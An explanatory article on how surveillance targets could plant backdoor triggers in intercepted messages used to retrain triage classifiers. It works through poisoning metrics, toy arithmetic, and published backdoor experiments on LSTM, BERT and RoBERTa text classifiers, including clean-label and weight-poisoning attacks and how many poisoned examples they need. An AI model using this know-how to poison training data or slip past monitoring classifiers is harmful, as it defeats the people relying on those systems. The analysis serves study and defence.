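# Backdoor triggers that a surveillance target could plant in its own text messages

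## What is the worry about retraining classifiers on intercepted messages?

Data poisoning means deliberately manipulating the data a machine-learning model learns from. One form creates a backdoor, a learned association that makes the model give a fixed answer whenever its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In a text model, the trigger can be a word, phrase, sentence structure or writing style.

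Intelligence agencies intercept far more messages than their analysts can read. To decide which ones a person should look at, some use triage classifiers, which are models that sort messages into fixed classes such as "of interest" and "of no interest". If an agency trains its classifier on intercepted messages, its surveillance targets write part of the training data. The targets may not know which of their messages the agency holds, but wording that recurs in those messages could still become a trigger, on purpose or by accident.

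### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a man texts his cousin to bring the ladder on Thursday, and an agency collects the text. If the analysts work in another language, a translation system translates it. Software would first have to transcribe a phone call. The triage classifier then scores the message, typically by estimating the probability that it belongs in the class "of interest". If the score exceeds a threshold, the message joins an analyst's queue. The analyst reads it, decides that it is only about a ladder, and marks it "of no interest". The training procedure will treat that mark, called a label, as the correct answer.

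So far the message has only been an input to the classifier. It becomes training data when the agency stores the text with its label and includes the pair in the next retraining, which updates the classifier with newly collected messages. Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the existing model. Training an existing model further on a smaller, task-specific set of examples is called fine-tuning. Both methods adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its answers on the stored messages come close to the stored labels. Neither the man who wrote the message nor the analyst who labeled it chose what the classifier would learn from the pair.

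The worry depends largely on which messages get labeled. Messages that score below the threshold mostly go unread, so no human labels them unless the agency sets aside a sample for checking. An agency short of labels might also use the classifier's own predictions as labels, in which case its mistakes become training data.

The nearest official account of such a loop concerns images. In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, described a "virtuous data cycle". According to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, computer vision first helps analysts see which images to look at, the analysts add their judgement, and the agency feeds their structured observations back into its AI systems. The steps would match the ones above if the images were messages, but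 Baker did not say that any agency does this with intercepts.

### Measuring a backdoor

Write the training set as *n* pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a message and *y* its label. A poisoned example is a pair whose message carries the trigger, and if there are *m* of them, the poisoning rate is *m*/*n*. The target class, *t*, is the label that the trigger is meant to produce. Researchers then report two figures:

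- Attack success rate: take test messages whose true label is not *t*, add the trigger to each, and count the share that the classifier now assigns to *t*.
- Clean accuracy: the share of messages without the trigger that the classifier labels correctly.

Suppose an agency retrains its classifier on 50,000 labelled messages, 100 of which contain the trigger. The poisoning rate is 0.2%. A tester then adds the trigger to 1,000 messages of interest that were not in the training data, and the classifier labels 900 of them "of no interest", so the attack success rate is 90%. If the classifier already mislabelled 80 of those messages without the trigger, the trigger accounts for 82 percentage points of that rate, so readers need this baseline to judge the trigger's effect. Clean accuracy may be 95% both before and after the poisoning, in which case an agency that tests only on ordinary messages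 would not notice the problem.

A surveillance target only partly fits the usual picture of an attacker. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the same pattern has to appear in both. A surveillance target has some control over each, since last year's messages may be in the training set and next month's will arrive as fresh inputs. But the target cannot control the model, its source code or the labels (poisoning without control of the labels is called a clean-label attack). The target also lacks what NIST calls query access, the ability to submit an input and receive the model's answer. Someone attacking a commercial spam filter can send mail to their own account and see where it lands, but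 a surveillance target can at most guess from what the agency does afterwards. This makes deliberate poisoning a good deal harder than it would be for an attacker who can test inputs.

### Code words, rewording and flooding

People have long hidden meaning from eavesdroppers, and most of their methods don't involve backdoors.

A code word is an ordinary word that correspondents have agreed to use with a hidden meaning. If "ladder" stands for a delivery of weapons, the message about Thursday passes because it looks harmless. It would get past a human reader just as easily, so the code word doesn't need to affect any model.

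NIST uses the term "evasion" for rewording a message to get past a classifier that has finished training. The writer changes the message until its score drops. This doesn't change the model, so the writer has to take the same care with the next message.

Flooding means sending many messages full of alarming words so that the system flags too many of them. It exploits associations the classifier already has and aims to exhaust the people who run the system. NIST would class the result as an availability breakdown, an attack that disrupts other people's use of a service, although poisoning can also cause such breakdowns.

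A backdoor differs from other ways of evading a classifier because the classifier learns the association between the trigger and the label "of no interest" in training, and then applies that label regardless of the rest of the message. Even a message that openly discussed an attack would be labeled "of no interest" if it contained the trigger. In principle, a backdoor could be identified by training the classifier again without the target's messages and comparing the results. The backdoor would be gone, while a code word, a clever rewording or a flood of messages would work as well as before.

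In practice, a code word can become a trigger without anyone intending it. If a group uses "ladder" in several hundred messages and analysts reasonably mark them all "of no interest", the retrained classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign that a message is harmless, which would give the group a backdoor it doesn't know about.

### A missed message or a false alarm

A backdoor's effect on an agency depends on its target class. If that class is "of no interest", the classifier passes over a message that an analyst should have read. If it is "of interest", the classifier flags harmless messages and wastes analysts' time. In *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), Shay Hershkovitz of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies describes the same two failures in public-health surveillance, which, when poisoned, can "cry wolf" with false alarms or "hide the wolf" by suppressing a real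 outbreak.

For an agency, a missed message is a worse problem than a false alarm, and harder to notice. Analysts review false alarms and label them as false, and those labels count against the trigger at the next retraining. A missed message gets no such correction because nobody reads it. Even a later attack may not show what went wrong. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a legal analysis of July 2026, points out that predictions about human behaviour have no fully observed ground truth, so when a model fails to flag someone who goes on to attack, the agency cannot know whether the model erred or the behaviour was unforeseeable.

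The trigger may be a word that thousands of uninvolved people use, and the classifier will flag them too. These false alarms waste analysts' time, and when a flag can lead to an arrest with little further review, some of these people could be arrested.

### What the public record contains

The fullest public account of models built on intercepts is *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025 by +972 Magazine from a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian. It reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, already uses small language models to classify information, to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew, and to search for keywords. These models effectively do triage. Two unnamed sources said they let the army find Palestinians who express anger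 at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers, and one described a model that picks out people whose words indicate "troublemaking". Several sources added that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial for six months at a time, so a model that wrongly flags someone can lead to their imprisonment.

The article's main subject is a much larger model, similar to ChatGPT, which was still in training in the second half of 2024. Three unnamed Israeli security sources confirmed that it exists. The best-known figure, 100 billion words of Arabic obtained partly through surveillance, comes from one unnamed source. Support for the project's general scale comes from a named person, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its lead in a public lecture in 2024. He said the team had set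 out to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever had. The Guardian's version of the story, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, identifies the surveillance data as telephone conversations and text messages. The Israeli army declined to answer specific questions and said only that professionals lead a rigorous process in any use of such tools.

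A security source in the investigation gave the example of a caller who tells someone to come outside because he is waiting by the school. The source said the call had no intelligence value, but that for training a model "it's gold". This matters for poisoning because an agency that trains on everyday talk keeps the kind of harmless, repetitive messages in which a habit of wording would build up.

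However, the reporting does not show that the unit retrains its classifiers on intercepted messages. +972 Magazine reports that the large model, unlike the smaller ones, trains on the unit's dataset of millions of conversations. The models reported to sort messages therefore do not learn from that dataset, and the article does not say what they do learn from. The large model had no confirmed use at the time, though sources expected officers to ask it about specific individuals. A model of this type also starts by learning to predict text without analysts' labels, so a link between a trigger and the label "of no interest" would have to form later, for instance if the unit fine-tuned the model for triage on labelled intercepts. One person's share of the initial training data would be tiny. Somebody who writes 1,000 words a day for ten years produces 3.65 million words, or about one in 27,000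 of the reported total. The same person's messages could make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set of a few thousand labelled messages.

Unit 8200's store of intercepts has since become slightly better documented. According to a later Guardian report, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services after an external inquiry's initial findings. Microsoft's decision to act on its own inquiry lends some weight to the reporting, but the description of an enormous repository of intercepted calls in a Dutch data centre again comes from unnamed sources.

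In the United States, officials have spoken more openly about triage than about training. David Imbordino, the head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), has said that triage is one of the uses of AI the agency is exploring. "Volume has always been a problem," he said, and AI can get analysts "to the nuggets" sooner (ExecutiveBiz, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). He also expects tasks that take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Some of this is apparently routine already. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief, says that an NSA program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts.

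The material available to such models is vast. Just Security reports nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025 under Section 702, the US law that permits warrantless collection aimed at foreigners abroad. Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection with no specific target. Under one program, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. But the article mostly discusses what language models could do with this material. Any analysis by the court that supervises Section 702 remains classified, and the article urges Congress to make agencies disclose how they train their models. It is therefore not publicly known whether any US agency trains a triage classifier on intercepts.

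Officials point to human review as the safeguard. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August 2026 that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was speaking of compliance with the law, but the same review would also supply the labels for retraining. If analysts merely confirmed what a model proposed, it would be retrained on its own predictions. +972 Magazine recalls its earlier reporting on Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants, in which sources described human oversight as a "rubber stamp".

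The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) says that inspectors at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees Britain's use of covert powers, now use a framework to identify AI use that falls within its oversight. The report also repeats a complaint about outdated IT systems for managing intercept material. An agency with poor records would struggle to trace a suspect training example to its origin. In its spring newsletter, IPCO (2025) announced a separate framework to help decision-makers judge whether a data-driven model is proportionate to its purpose.

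### Dormant poisoning, and the missing case

Hershkovitz counts intelligence work among the areas that poisoning threatens, along with targeting, cyber defence and public services. The primer's central argument is that an adversary can influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network. Agencies fine-tune publicly available models and draw on public datasets, so corrupted material in either can reach them through their own routine work. Interception offers a shorter route because the agency collects the adversary's material itself, so the adversary doesn't have to plant it in a public dataset and hope that an agency picks it up.

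The primer has a section on dormant poisoning, in which a model works properly for months or years until a particular condition sets off the poisoned behaviour. Its examples are mostly military, such as a visual pattern on vehicles or radio interference that occurs only in a conflict. Hershkovitz argues that routine evaluation misses such triggers because they never arise in peacetime. A trigger in a target's own messages, however, has to recur in the intercepts to enter the training data, so it may well appear in the agency's test data too. But the test messages that contain it are harmless, so the evaluation counts the classifier as correct when it labels them harmless. The error appears only when a message of interest contains the trigger.

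However, there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, manipulations of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network's efforts to place content where language models will absorb it, and a study of poisoned dosage data for the drug warfarin. None involves a surveillance target and a triage classifier. Tay comes closest, since its users changed its behaviour through the messages they sent it, but they could watch the results in real time and there was no hidden trigger. Spam filtering is an older parallel, because a spam filter also learns from messages that its adversaries write. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

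Neither the Unit 8200 investigation nor Just Security's analysis reports such a case. But press investigations, a legal commentary and a policy primer are limited evidence, and nobody appears to have searched court records, declassified files or incident databases for one. Cases could also go unreported, because an agency might not notice a backdoor in its own classifier and would have good reason to keep quiet about one it found.

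## Why would a classifier learn a code word instead of the message's meaning?

Training rewards any feature that helps a classifier match the stored labels, so the classifier can learn the wrong thing even when nobody attacks it. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. A backdoor trigger is a shortcut that somebody can use on purpose.

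*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases of shortcut learning from across machine learning. One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Other models recognised cows on grass but failed to recognise them on a beach.

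In a small demonstration, they also trained a standard neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, number of white pixels, or location. A person would go by shape, but the network learned location. New test images with the same layout didn't reveal the mistake, because the location rule worked on them too. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing. For the same reason, an agency that tests its classifier on messages from the same stream as its training data can't tell whether the classifier learned a code word or the message's meaning.

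Geirhos and colleagues argue that a model trained to tell two classes apart will use any feature that reliably does so in its training data, without learning what a typical member of either class looks like. More data doesn't necessarily help, because large datasets also have systematic quirks.

Text classifiers also take shortcuts. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they met a word such as "nobody" or "never". He and colleagues argue that a backdoor is the same kind of association, but planted by an attacker.

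### A toy classifier

Naive Bayes is an old method, familiar from spam filters, with arithmetic that is easy to follow. It counts how often each word or phrase occurs in each class and treats each term as separate evidence.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 labelled messages, 9,000 of no interest and 1,000 of interest. The phrase "bring the ladder" occurs in 200 of them, all of no interest. The classifier needs to estimate how likely the phrase is in each class. For the class "of interest" the raw estimate would be 0 out of 1,000, and a zero would let this one phrase overrule everything else in a message. Programmers therefore usually apply add-one smoothing, which pretends that each class contained one more message with the phrase and one more without it:

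- Of no interest: (200 + 1) / (9,000 + 2) ≈ 0.0223
- Of interest: (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) ≈ 0.0010

The phrase is about 22 times as likely to appear in a message of no interest as in one of interest, so when it appears, the classifier multiplies the odds that the message is of no interest by about 22.

Suppose a new message openly discusses an attack, and the class sizes and all the other words give odds of 10 to 1 that it is of interest, a probability of 91%. If the message also contains "bring the ladder", the odds fall by a factor of 22, to about 0.45 to 1, and the probability falls to 31%. With a threshold of 50%, no analyst would see the message.

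A real stream of intercepts probably contains a much smaller share of messages of interest. Suppose the agency has 99,000 messages of no interest and 1,000 of interest, with the phrase in the same 200 harmless ones. The estimate for "of no interest" drops to 201/99,002, or about 0.0020, while the estimate for "of interest" doesn't change. The phrase now lowers the odds that a message is of interest by a factor of only about 2. For the message about the attack, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to roughly 5 to 1, and the classifier still flags it.

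The model learns little from a phrase tied to the majority class, the harmless messages, because the phrase has become rare among them too. It occurs in 0.2% of harmless messages. At that rate, we would expect it in about two of the 1,000 messages of interest, so finding it in none is weak evidence that it never occurs in such messages.

An agency can remove this protection by accident if it balances the two classes before training. Developers often do this because a classifier that labeled every message "of no interest" would be right 99% of the time on such data. If they copy each message of interest 99 times, or give it 99 times the weight, the phrase appears to be absent from 99,000 messages of interest, and the factor rises to 201, which gives the phrase much more influence. If they discard harmless messages at random until 1,000 remain, only about two of those left contain the phrase,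 and the factor is about 3, so the phrase has little influence.

### Measuring the association

He and colleagues measure how strongly a feature goes with a label by a z-statistic, which they take from earlier work on flaws in language datasets:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of training messages that contain the feature, *p̂* is the share of those messages that have the label, and *p* is the share expected if the feature had nothing to do with the label. He et al. assume that *p* equals the label's share of the whole training set. The statistic is the gap between the observed and expected shares, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation.

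For the smaller training set, *p̂* is 1, *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 200, so *z* is 0.1/0.0212, or about 4.7. For the larger one, *p* is 0.99 and *z* is 0.01/0.0070, or about 1.4. If you draw 200 messages at random, the chance that all are of no interest is less than one in a billion in the smaller set and about one in seven in the larger. In the larger set, plenty of ordinary words would therefore appear only in messages of no interest by luck.

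| Training set (of no interest / of interest) | Factor towards "of no interest" | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 99,000 / 1,000 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 99,000 / 1,000, rare class copied 99 times | 201 | 14 |
| 99,000 / 1,000, common class cut to 1,000 | 3 | 1.4 |

A feature can have a high *z* without being a shortcut. The word "detonator" would presumably score high for "of interest", and an agency would want its classifier to use it. The statistic assumes that no single word should predict a label, which makes sense for a test of language understanding but less so for triage. He and colleagues nevertheless built a data filter on it, because the triggers in their experiments were extreme outliers. They had poisoned 20% of the training examples, which is more than 13,000 sentences in their film-review dataset. By the formula, a trigger present in all of those sentences would have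 a *z* of around 100. The phrase in the toy example appears in only 2% of the smaller set and 0.2% of the larger, so it is far less conspicuous.

### How neural classifiers differ from the toy

Naive Bayes gives a phrase the same factor in every message. A neural network combines features in ways that Geirhos and colleagues describe as potentially highly non-linear, so the same phrase may strongly affect how it classifies one message and have no effect on another. The factor of 22 therefore can't be used to predict what a neural classifier would do.

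Naive Bayes and a neural classifier also learn differently from easy examples. Naive Bayes counts every message in full. A neural classifier learns from its errors, and with the usual training objective, each message changes the model in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and the label. If the other words in a harmless message already put it at 98% "of no interest", the gap is only 0.02, and the model learns little about the trigger from that message. The gap is close to 1 when a message that looks alarming is labeled "of no interest". If a trigger recurs in such messages, relying on it is the easiest way for the model to close the gap. Someone who can assign wrong labels can create many of these large gaps, while writing ordinary harmless messages mostly creates small ones.

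A naive Bayes classifier learns nothing about a phrase that isn't in its training data. Neural classifiers, however, represent words as lists of numbers, and training one to fit some words also changes how it classifies others. In principle, a phrase could therefore become a trigger without appearing in the training data, and one of the early experiments produced this effect.

### Three experiments with words and phrases

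Researchers showed in 2019 and 2020 that text classifiers learn planted words and phrases. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and the attacker chose the labels in all of them.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained an LSTM to sort 10,000 film reviews into positive and negative. An LSTM is a type of network that reads a text word by word and was common before today's language models. Before training, they inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at random positions in 50 to 500 negative reviews and relabeled those reviews as positive, which makes this a label-flipping attack. They then inserted the sentence into 300 test reviews and counted how many the model classified as positive, averaging over five runs.

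| Poisoning rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58% | 73% | 78% |
| 1% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Clean accuracy was 84.5% without poisoning and stayed above 83% throughout. Dai and Chen give no attack success rate for the unpoisoned model, but a model that gets about 15% of reviews wrong would probably have called some of the 300 negative reviews positive anyway. The lowest success rates in the table therefore somewhat overstate the trigger's effect, although this baseline hardly matters at a poisoning rate of 2%.

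Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, gave their attacker much more power. The attacker publishes a language model whose parameters already contain the backdoor, and a victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean, correctly labelled data. The attacker controls the data, labels and training procedure before publication, but has no control over the fine-tuning. The triggers were short, rare strings such as "cf" and "mb". Kurita and colleagues wanted rare triggers because a common word like "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, where people would notice it, and because fine-tuning on many harmless examples of the word would probably overwrite the association.

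With their full method, the backdoor survived fine-tuning and made the classifier label virtually all negative film reviews as positive. It also worked on an offensive-language detector. Five company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, worked as well as the rare strings, so a trigger need not look like gibberish. The backdoor was less effective on spam filters, where even an attacker who knew the victim's fine-tuning data could get only 58% of spam emails classified as "not spam" without noticeably damaging the classifier. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain such strong signs of being spam, like repeated talk of get-rich-quick schemes, that the trigger could not outweigh them. Similarly, in the toy example, a factor of 22 would not hide a message if the other evidence favored flagging it by 1,000 to 1.

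The third experiment needed the fewest examples. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 poisoned examples to a set of about 67,000 short film-review sentences, less than 0.1% of the total. Each was a negative sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" labelled "positive", so the attacker again set the labels. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was then trained on this set. It classified all 100 negative test sentences containing the film's title as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time with two other phrases, "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor".

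Dai and Chen achieved a success rate of 58% to 78% with fifty examples in a much smaller training set. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but so may the length of the texts. Sentences in the dataset that Wallace and colleagues used average about 11 words, so a six-word title makes up a large part of each, whereas Dai and Chen's reviews could run to hundreds of words. Text messages are closer in length to the short sentences, so a recurring phrase would be relatively prominent in them, although none of these experiments used text messages.

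Wallace and colleagues then used a search procedure to replace the words of the film's title in the poisoned examples until none remained, which produced strings like "J flows brilliant is great". With 50 such examples, the model still classified 49% of the negative test sentences about the film as positive. A naive Bayes classifier would have had no count for the title.

### From code word to trigger

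In all three experiments, the attacker arranged the labels so that the trigger went with the target class. A code word is less likely to create a backdoor, because the messages in which a sender most needs it are the ones an agency would label "of interest" if it understood them.

If a group uses "ladder" only for weapons deliveries, the classifier can associate the word with "of no interest" only while the code fools the analysts. Once the analysts learn what "ladder" means, they will label new messages correctly and can correct the old labels.

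After that, a code word that occurs only in sensitive messages makes the group's messages easier to flag. In the larger toy training set, if a word appears in five messages of interest and nowhere else, its estimated probability is about 590 times higher for the "of interest" class than for the harmless class. The class imbalance, which weakened the harmless phrase, makes the code word stronger evidence because the word is absent from all 99,000 harmless messages.

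For the word to predict the opposite, it has to be common in harmless messages too. Suppose that "ladder" appears in 200 harmless messages and five sensitive ones, all correctly labelled. In the set with 9,000 harmless messages, the word still favours "of no interest", by a factor of about 3.7. In the set with 99,000, it favours "of interest" by a factor of about 2.9. The direction depends on whether the word appears in a larger share of the harmless messages or of the sensitive ones. With 200 harmless uses, the word would have to appear in 22 sensitive messages to favour "of interest" in the smaller set, but only two in the larger set.

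The accidental backdoor is therefore possible, but only under particular conditions. The group would have to talk about real ladders often, or its code would have to fool analysts for a long time. The training set also could not be too lopsided, unless the agency had balanced it by copying messages. Each sensitive message that analysts recognise weakens the association, but the agency loses this correction once the classifier passes over the messages.

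### Finding the substituted word

An unusual word choice can give away a code, so analysts don't always need an informant to break it. In *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text*, Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn (2008) studied how to detect such substitutions, with intercepted messages in mind. They described the first step of mass interception at that time as a scan for words on a watchlist. People who suspect such a scan may replace the listed words, and Fong and colleagues report that al Qaeda for a time used "wedding" for "attack".

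Their detector looked for words that fit badly with their surroundings. One of its measures, sentence oddity, uses search-engine counts. It divides the number of web pages that contain all the words of a sentence except the suspect one by the number that contain all of them. A word that belongs in the sentence should occur on many of the same pages as the other words, so leaving it out should not raise the count much. The ratio was 2.4 for "we expect that the attack will happen tonight" and 3.5 when "campaign" replaced "attack".

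On its own, this measure caught only 51% of altered sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron, and wrongly flagged 21% of unaltered ones. But the measures made different mistakes, and a decision tree that combined them caught 95% of altered sentences with 11% false positives. On more formal prose from 1961, it caught 84% with 16% false positives.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. To make the test sentences, Fong and colleagues replaced the first noun with the one next to it in a frequency list, which turned "my lunch contained white tuna" into "my package contained white tuna". People who agree on a code in advance can choose a word that fits the context better. For example, "wedding" can stand for "attack" because both have a place, a time and people who must all arrive. Fong and colleagues note that this substitution was aimed at human readers.

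False positives are the larger obstacle. If one sentence in a million contains a substitution, a classifier with a false positive rate of 10% flags about 100,000 innocent sentences for every altered one. Fong and colleagues suggest flagging a message only if at least three of its sentences look altered, and estimate that this would reduce false positives to about 1.2% of ten-sentence messages. That estimate seems too low, because the rate would be about 7% if errors in different sentences are independent. Requiring four altered-looking sentences would lower it to 1.3%, but many text messages don't have four sentences.

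However, Skillicorn had earlier shown that making the same substitution in many messages creates correlations that software can find, if the replacement word is much more or less common than the original. A trigger also has to recur to affect training, so the repetition needed to teach the classifier also exposes the word to the analyst.

### Newer work on coded language

Current detectors rely more on context. In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, for example, Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find drug slang in online forums without paying people to label sentences. They started from 46 unambiguous drug names and treated every sentence containing one as an example of drug talk. A classifier trained directly on those sentences could succeed by memorising the 46 names, so they replaced the name with a blank, and the main part of their model had to judge from the surrounding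 words whether a drug name belonged there. A smaller part did see the word, but they kept its weight at 10% or less because a higher weight led to severe overfitting and made the model miss many terms.

They tested the context model on 2,000 hand-labelled sentences from Reddit and from the forum of Silk Road, a defunct online drug market, leaving out any that contained the 46 names. In the Reddit half, it found 101 of 178 different slang terms, while three methods that compile a list of suspicious words found 22 on average. The list methods were often right about the words they flagged, but they missed about three quarters or more of the slang uses in that half. But about a third of the words the context model flagged in the Reddit sentences were not drug slang, partly because some contexts are ambiguous. For example, "Oh boy do I love" could continue with "ketamine" or "Fridays".

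The design shows that a classifier can learn from the rest of the message if its developers blank out the word it would otherwise rely on. The drawback for a triage system is that developers have to know which words to blank out, and a list of drug names would not include a recurring harmless phrase.

Large language models can work without a list of code words because they have already learned a lot about how people use words. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had three of these models classify TikTok and Bluesky posts by whether they contained coded language. When the prompt described coding methods in detail, the models classified about 83% to 84% of posts correctly. Two conventional classifiers that count words or strings of letters reached only 68%, while always answering "not coded" would have scored 55%. The researchers tested these classifiers on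 posts whose code words did not appear in the training data, so memorising old code words did not help. The comparison is relevant because, as they point out, people replace code words once others recognise them.

Those figures come from public posts, partly selected because they contained likely code words, and many of the expressions may well have been in a language model's training data. If two people privately agree to use "ladder" as a code word, there are no public examples of that use for a model to learn from. Smaller models also do much worse. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a benchmark of coded language in Chinese online reviews, reports that on ambiguous homophones, words that sound like the intended one, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.63 and Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run in-house, had 0.26. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between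 0 and 1. Unit 8200 reportedly relies on small models for its sorting, though nobody has published how they handle coded Arabic.

### A distinctive word is also a search term

An analyst who suspects a code word can search for it. If "bring the ladder" occurs in 200 of 10,000 messages and one group wrote all 200, the search returns only that group's messages. This gives the agency a list of correspondents and a list of training examples to check or remove. A word that recurs and that few other people use is easy for a classifier to learn, but the same properties make it a precise search term. Unit 8200 reportedly already has software that searches its intercepts for keywords, so this would take no new technology.

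A common word makes the group harder to find by searching, but it is also a weaker trigger. Suppose the 200 messages contain a word that other people use in 5% of their messages, whether or not the messages are of interest. A search of the smaller toy set returns about 700 messages, and the group wrote fewer than a third of them. But the factor by which the word favours "of no interest" falls from 22 to 1.4, because the word also occurs in messages of interest.

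Such a search can harm people who have nothing to do with the group. In a large store of intercepts, most messages containing the word "wedding" would be about real weddings, so an agency that flagged every hit would end up investigating people such as caterers.

The poisoned examples from which Wallace and colleagues removed the film's title are an exception, since searching for the title would not find them. But for that attack, the attacker must assign the labels and run a search procedure on their own models. The attack also produces odd sentences such as "J flows brilliant is great", which might go unnoticed in a film-review dataset but would raise questions in a text to a cousin.

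## What changes when the writer does not choose the labels?

In the experiments of Dai and Chen, Kurita and colleagues, and Wallace and colleagues, the attacker supplied both the text and its label. A surveillance target writes only the text, and the agency later labels the message as of interest or not. The closest published model of this situation is the clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries its correct label. It usually needs many more poisoned examples than a label-flipping attack, because the classifier can already predict the label "of no interest" from the content of a harmless message and so learns little about the trigger.

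### The two attacks side by side

Let *t* be the target class and *A*(*x*) the message *x* with the trigger added. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, define the two attacks by the examples the attacker starts from:

- Label flipping: take a pair (*x*, *y*) with *y* ≠ *t* and add (*A*(*x*), *t*) to the training set.
- Clean-label: take a pair (*x*, *y*) with *y* = *t* and add (*A*(*x*), *t*) to the training set.

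Suppose the label *t* is "of no interest" and the trigger is "bring the ladder". A label-flipping attacker adds the phrase to a message about an attack and labels the message "of no interest". A clean-label attacker adds it to a message about dinner, which would get that label anyway. Both want the classifier to pass over a later message that contains the phrase and is about an attack. In the clean-label case, the trigger appeared only with harmless content in training, but it now has to outweigh alarming content.

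Label flipping, which many papers call a "dirty-label" attack, is easier to spot than a clean-label attack because a careful reader of a poisoned example can see that the label is wrong. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that clean-label attacks are difficult mainly because the trigger has to fit into an existing text without distorting its meaning. A surveillance target has less trouble with this because he can write the whole message around the trigger.

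A label can also be more or less clean. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to measure this by whether a human would assign the same label. By that standard, a coded message about weapons that is labeled harmless has a clean label if any reader would think it was about a ladder, even though the label is wrong. The classifier probably learns no more about the trigger from this message than from one about a real ladder, because the rest of the text looks just as harmless.

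### Why correct labels teach less

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *KALLIMA*, explain the difficulty with a rough formula, in which τ is the trigger:

*P*(*t* | *x*, τ) ∝ *P*(*t* | *x*) × *P*(*t* | τ)

Training pushes the left side of the formula towards 1 for every poisoned example. If the content alone makes the label almost certain, *P*(*t* | *x*) is already close to 1 and the trigger's factor doesn't have to grow. If the content points to the other class, training can only succeed by raising the trigger's factor. The formula assumes that content and trigger contribute independently, which is a simplification for a neural network.

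A neural classifier learns from the gap between its prediction and the label, which also favors the attack with flipped labels. The gap is about 0.02 for a plainly harmless message and close to 1 for an alarming one with a flipped label. In practice the difference between the attacks is smaller, because a classifier at the start of training has large gaps on every message, and the trigger can gain some weight before the model has learned to use the content. According to Gupta and Krishna, a clean-label attack typically needs eight to ten times as many poisoned examples.

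### How many examples the attack needed

Gupta and Krishna tested this on BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), to do natural language inference (MNLI), and to recognise spam among Enron emails. The trigger was a rare string of letters, and the target classes were "positive", "entailment" and "not spam".

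Label flipping reached a 100% attack success rate on all three tasks with fewer than 300 poisoned examples. With similar numbers, the clean-label attack stayed below 60%. To get close to 100%, it needed far more:

| Dataset | Accuracy without poisoning | Clean-label examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 1,500 |
| SST-2 | 95.4% | almost 3,000 |
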